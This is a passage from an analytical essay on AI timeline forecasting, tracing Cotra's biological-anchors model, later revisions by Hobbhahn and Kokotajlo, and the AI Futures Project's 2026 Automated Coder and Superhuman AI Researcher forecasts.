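The discovery that language models work best with far more training data per parameter than GPT-3 had received pushed slightly the other way. Cotra set the size of her model by comparison with the brain, so more data per parameter meant more computation. A commenter found this backwards, because developers could still use the old recipe, and discovering a better one can only make training cheaper. Another reader reconciled the two views by explaining that the finding raises the computation required if the forecaster holds model size fixed and assumes that brains learn in the most efficient way, but lowers it if the forecaster holds performance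 fixed.

Readers also questioned the shape of the new forecast, which added five percentage points between 2026 and 2030, 20 in the next six years, 15 in the four years after that, and only 10 in the 2040s. Cotra replied that the slowdown in the 2040s reflected spending, which could not keep growing at the pace of the boom if transformative AI had not arrived by then. She conceded that more reflection might change the other numbers.

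Cotra also listed pressures that could have biased her revision. She could have moved her dates too little because a big change would make her earlier view look unreasonable. She could have moved them too far because most of her friends expected transformative AI soon, and because for two years she had heard complaints that her dates were too late and almost none that they were too early. She could not say which pressure was stronger.

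Her forecast has since moved even earlier. In a later comment, she gave a 25% chance by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2031 or 2032 of a milestone substantially weaker than transformative AI. The 2020 model gave transformative AI about a 5% chance by the first date and 10% by the second. Because the milestones differ, the fivefold difference overstates how far her forecast moved.

### Hobbhahn's and Kokotajlo's versions

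Marius Hobbhahn, who had criticised Cotra's use of a single value for each trend, cut the weight of the evolution hypothesis from 10% to 3%. This change alone has little effect. If the other five hypotheses share the freed seven percentage points in proportion to their weights, the hand calculation gives 55% by 2050 instead of 52%, and the median moves from 2048 to 2046.

Kokotajlo went much further. He thought Cotra's whole distribution for the 2020 compute requirement belonged "substantially to the left", at smaller amounts, and worried that better algorithms would reduce the requirement faster than she projected. He also wanted to use the model to forecast a different event, the point after which people can no longer change how the arrival of AI turns out. His median was around 2030.

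People argued about that number in January 2026, in the discussion under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025). In that post, Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy of letting forecasts like Cotra's steer its grants and asked insiders to prove him wrong. A participant asked whether Yudkowsky valued Kokotajlo's work, since Kokotajlo saw it as building on Cotra's. Kokotajlo confirmed that he saw it that way, and said he had gone through her spreadsheet, adjusted each parameter until it seemed right to him, and ended up with "something like median 2030".

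Yudkowsky answered that if the same method could produce 2030 or 2050 equally well, Kokotajlo should admit that "the intuition comes first" and that he had then looked for parameters to match it. Kokotajlo did not think it had happened in that order. He recalled that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he found it hard to be sure what had caused what. He agreed that people tend to fit models to their intuitions and said he embraced this. He sees a model as a tool for stating, refining and sometimes changing intuitions.

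Yudkowsky is right that the model leaves its user a great deal of freedom, but it doesn't support the two dates equally well. With Cotra's prices, budgets and algorithmic progress, a median of 2030 requires near certainty in something like the lifetime hypothesis. A forecaster who prefers 2030 has to defend either that near certainty or a faster trend, and other people can check the trend. Astral Codex Ten found that algorithmic progress was much faster than Cotra had assumed, which settles part of the disagreement in Kokotajlo's favour. The compute requirement is still a matter of judgment, and the model doesn't resolve that part of the disagreement.

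Another participant compared Cotra's model to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying factors such as the share of stars with planets. Drake's own inputs implied between 1,000 and 100 million civilisations, but nobody has found one. The participant blamed the numbers rather than the equation, and thought the natural response to Cotra's errors was to correct her parameters. Yudkowsky preferred to say "I don't know", though when pressed for a direction he had told Cotra that her dates were too late.

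### Kokotajlo's case against averaging

Kokotajlo rejected the framework's numbers but had an unusually high opinion of the framework itself, which he compared to a climate model. He thought other ways of forecasting AI were more like extending a line through past temperatures, listing factors that might push the temperature up or down, or polling people with vaguely relevant credentials.

Kokotajlo objected to a common way of using Cotra's model, in which a forecaster averages its date with one based on trends in world economic growth. An average gives a method that uses little information the same weight as one that uses a lot. He thought forecasters should instead start from Cotra's model, extend it to cover whatever they think it leaves out, and adjust the result for anything they can't model.

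Epoch AI did roughly what he advised against, although it gave unequal weights:

| Forecast | Weight | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 50% | 8% | 47% | 78% |
| Semi-informative priors | 28% | 6% | 11% | 20% |
| Phase transitions and AGI | 16% | 3% | 8% | 21% |
| Insights-based model | 3% | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| Whole brain emulation | 3% | 1% | 25% | 88% |
| Weighted average | | 8% | 27% | 54% |

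The semi-informative priors come from a separate Open Philanthropy report, which estimated the chance of success mostly from how long people had been trying. Averaging the five forecasts moves the median from 2052 to 2089, although Cotra's forecast gets half the weight.

Kokotajlo's rule would have done better for these five forecasts, because every alternative put most of its probability later than Cotra did, and her forecast was already too late. But under his rule, all the variations share any flaws in the framework. Anyone who followed the rule in 2020 and kept Cotra's limits on algorithmic progress would have forecast too late a date, whatever weights they chose.

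### One range taken from six hypotheses

Some newer models reuse Cotra's distribution without her weights. GATE, Epoch AI's 2025 model of how automation by AI would change the economy, uses 1e36.5 FLOP (about 3e36) as the computation that would allow AI to do all human work. That figure and its range, from 1e33 to 1e41, come from Cotra's distribution.

GATE's central value is about a hundred times the medium-horizon median and lies between that and the long-horizon median. The range runs from a little below the genome median to the evolution median. It therefore leaves out the medians of the two hypotheses that forecasters with early dates favour, lifetime (1e28 FLOP) and short-horizon (1e31 FLOP). GATE's users can change the central value, but they can't see from it that a quarter of Cotra's weight was on those two hypotheses. Cotra's 2022 revision moved toward them.

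### Three ways to set one number

Kokotajlo now works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. The group's model resembles Cotra's in structure, setting a requirement in effective compute and simulating when developers will reach it. Its milestone, however, is an Automated Coder, an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give it up. This is a much lower bar than a transformed economy, but close to the one Cotra adopted in 2022.

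The first version, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), set the requirement using METR's time horizons, which measure the length of programming tasks that AI can complete. It put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because it predicted that AI would help less with AI research before that point. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months.

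Time horizons have two weaknesses as an anchor. Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon is long enough. Forecasters also disagree about how sharply the trend will accelerate, which can change the predicted date a great deal. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) therefore added two other ways to set the requirement.

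The one they trust most uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. If AI doubles an engineer's speed, the uplift is 2, and the part that AI adds is uplift minus 1. They assume that this part grows exponentially:

months until Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The part that AI adds has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. That gives May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives:

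| Change | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift needed is 32 | September 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | spring 2030 |

The forecast hardly depends on the uplift needed, which the forecasters could only estimate. It depends far more on the uplift today, although that is a fact about the present. The figure of 4 for today's uplift is the average in a survey of Anthropic's employees in April 2026. The figure of 1.04 is the low end of a METR study, which METR thought was biased downwards because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound.

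The doubling time also rests on Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Some of that growth may come from changes in who answered and how Anthropic summarised the answers, because the 1.25 is the median answer of 30 heavy users of the company's coding tool and the 4 is a geometric mean from a later survey.

The remaining method uses revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure that combines many tests of AI. The forecasters extend that relationship and guess what the company's annual revenue would be when it reaches the Automated Coder. Revenue also depends on prices and on how much computation a company uses to serve customers. They tried to allow for this by assuming that revenue would grow five- to sevenfold a year instead of the recent tenfold.

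### What the new anchors replaced

None of the three methods uses a biological quantity. Cotra used biology because nobody agreed on how to measure progress in AI itself. By 2026 forecasters had several ways to measure it, but they still have to decide how far along each measure the milestone lies, which was also the hard part of Cotra's forecast. Deciding what time horizon is long enough for an Automated Coder is much like deciding how long a training example has to be for a transformative model.

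Each forecaster still has to decide how much weight to give each of the three methods, and the model combines the methods using those weights, as Cotra's did. The AI Futures Project gives uplift the most weight because the level of uplift that corresponds to an Automated Coder is clearer than the equivalent level for the other methods, and because uplift's growth looks closer to exponential than that of time horizons. Time horizons are easier to measure than uplift, and they track coding ability more directly than revenue does.

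This mixture is compatible with Kokotajlo's earlier objection to averaging, because all three methods estimate the same parameter within one model. The rest of the model, such as the growth of computation and the effect of AI on research, does not depend on which anchor sets the requirement.

The three methods gave similar dates, so their weights made little difference. Cotra's weights also made little difference to her median, but only because hypotheses thirteen orders of magnitude apart balanced each other out. Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods had agreed "independently", and this made him somewhat more confident. The methods were only partly independent, since the same people chose the parameters for all three and ran them through the same model.

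The forecasters tried to guard against the fault Yudkowsky described by not looking at the resulting dates while choosing parameters, though they said they might still have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Eli Lifland saw the results of the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift parameters. Kokotajlo said he had only guessed the parameters and had not worked out the dates in his head. Choosing parameters without looking at the dates is a better safeguard than Cotra's check that equal weights gave a similar answer, but it can't remove a bias that is already in the guesses.

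The final forecasts still differed widely:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These dates assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. They differ partly because each forecaster adjusted the model's results differently. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of data. He had made a similar correction to an earlier model, which gave a median of December 2028 for a slightly stronger milestone, and he thought his own forecast of 2030 now looked more accurate. Halstead lowered the model's probability for January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and for January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Cotra had reserved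 probability inside her mixture for the possibility that all her hypotheses were too low. Lifland and Halstead instead adjusted the model's final distribution, which lets them allow for any kind of error but makes the size of the adjustment harder to justify.

Kokotajlo moved his date one month earlier because of another check, which compared real progress with the detailed predictions in *AI 2027*. The group estimated that the world was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028.

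### The November 2026 forecast

Less than three months later, the group changed its forecast sharply. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts the resulting speed-up from AI at 1.7 times. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

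They now forecast a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They used several simple models and a filtered version of their own:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
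| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving its own software | some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

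Research taste is the ability to choose good experiments. Most of the simple models leave out the further speed-up that more automation would bring, so their dates may be too late. Self-reports may overstate the speed-up, which would make the dates too early.

As the last row shows, the model runs many simulated futures, each with its own parameters, and the forecasters keep only the ones that match what METR observed. This filtering applies Bayes' rule by elimination. Cotra similarly ruled out amounts of computation that had already been tried, but she then set her weights by judgment, whereas the filter sets the new probabilities automatically.

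A surprising observation can change a forecast substantially, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 10% of the simulated futures are fast and 90% are slow, and the 1.7-fold speed-up appears by November 2026 in 30% of the fast ones and 1% of the slow ones. The speed-up then appears in 3.9% of all the futures, and observing it raises the probability of a fast future from 10% to 77%.

When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later, because this implied slower growth since May than in most runs that reach 1.7. The forecast therefore depends on which observations they impose. A result so unlikely under the model also suggests that the model is wrong somewhere. The forecasters looked for the fault in its parameters and structure but reached no strong conclusion.

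They all expect the Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They put the chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

METR's report influenced the forecasters more than any other evidence, but METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, an assumption that reproduces the figure of 1.7, the low end of that range corresponds to a speed-up from AI of about 1.2 times. The forecasters used the same value for May, so at the low end the speed-up from AI would not have increased in the six months since.
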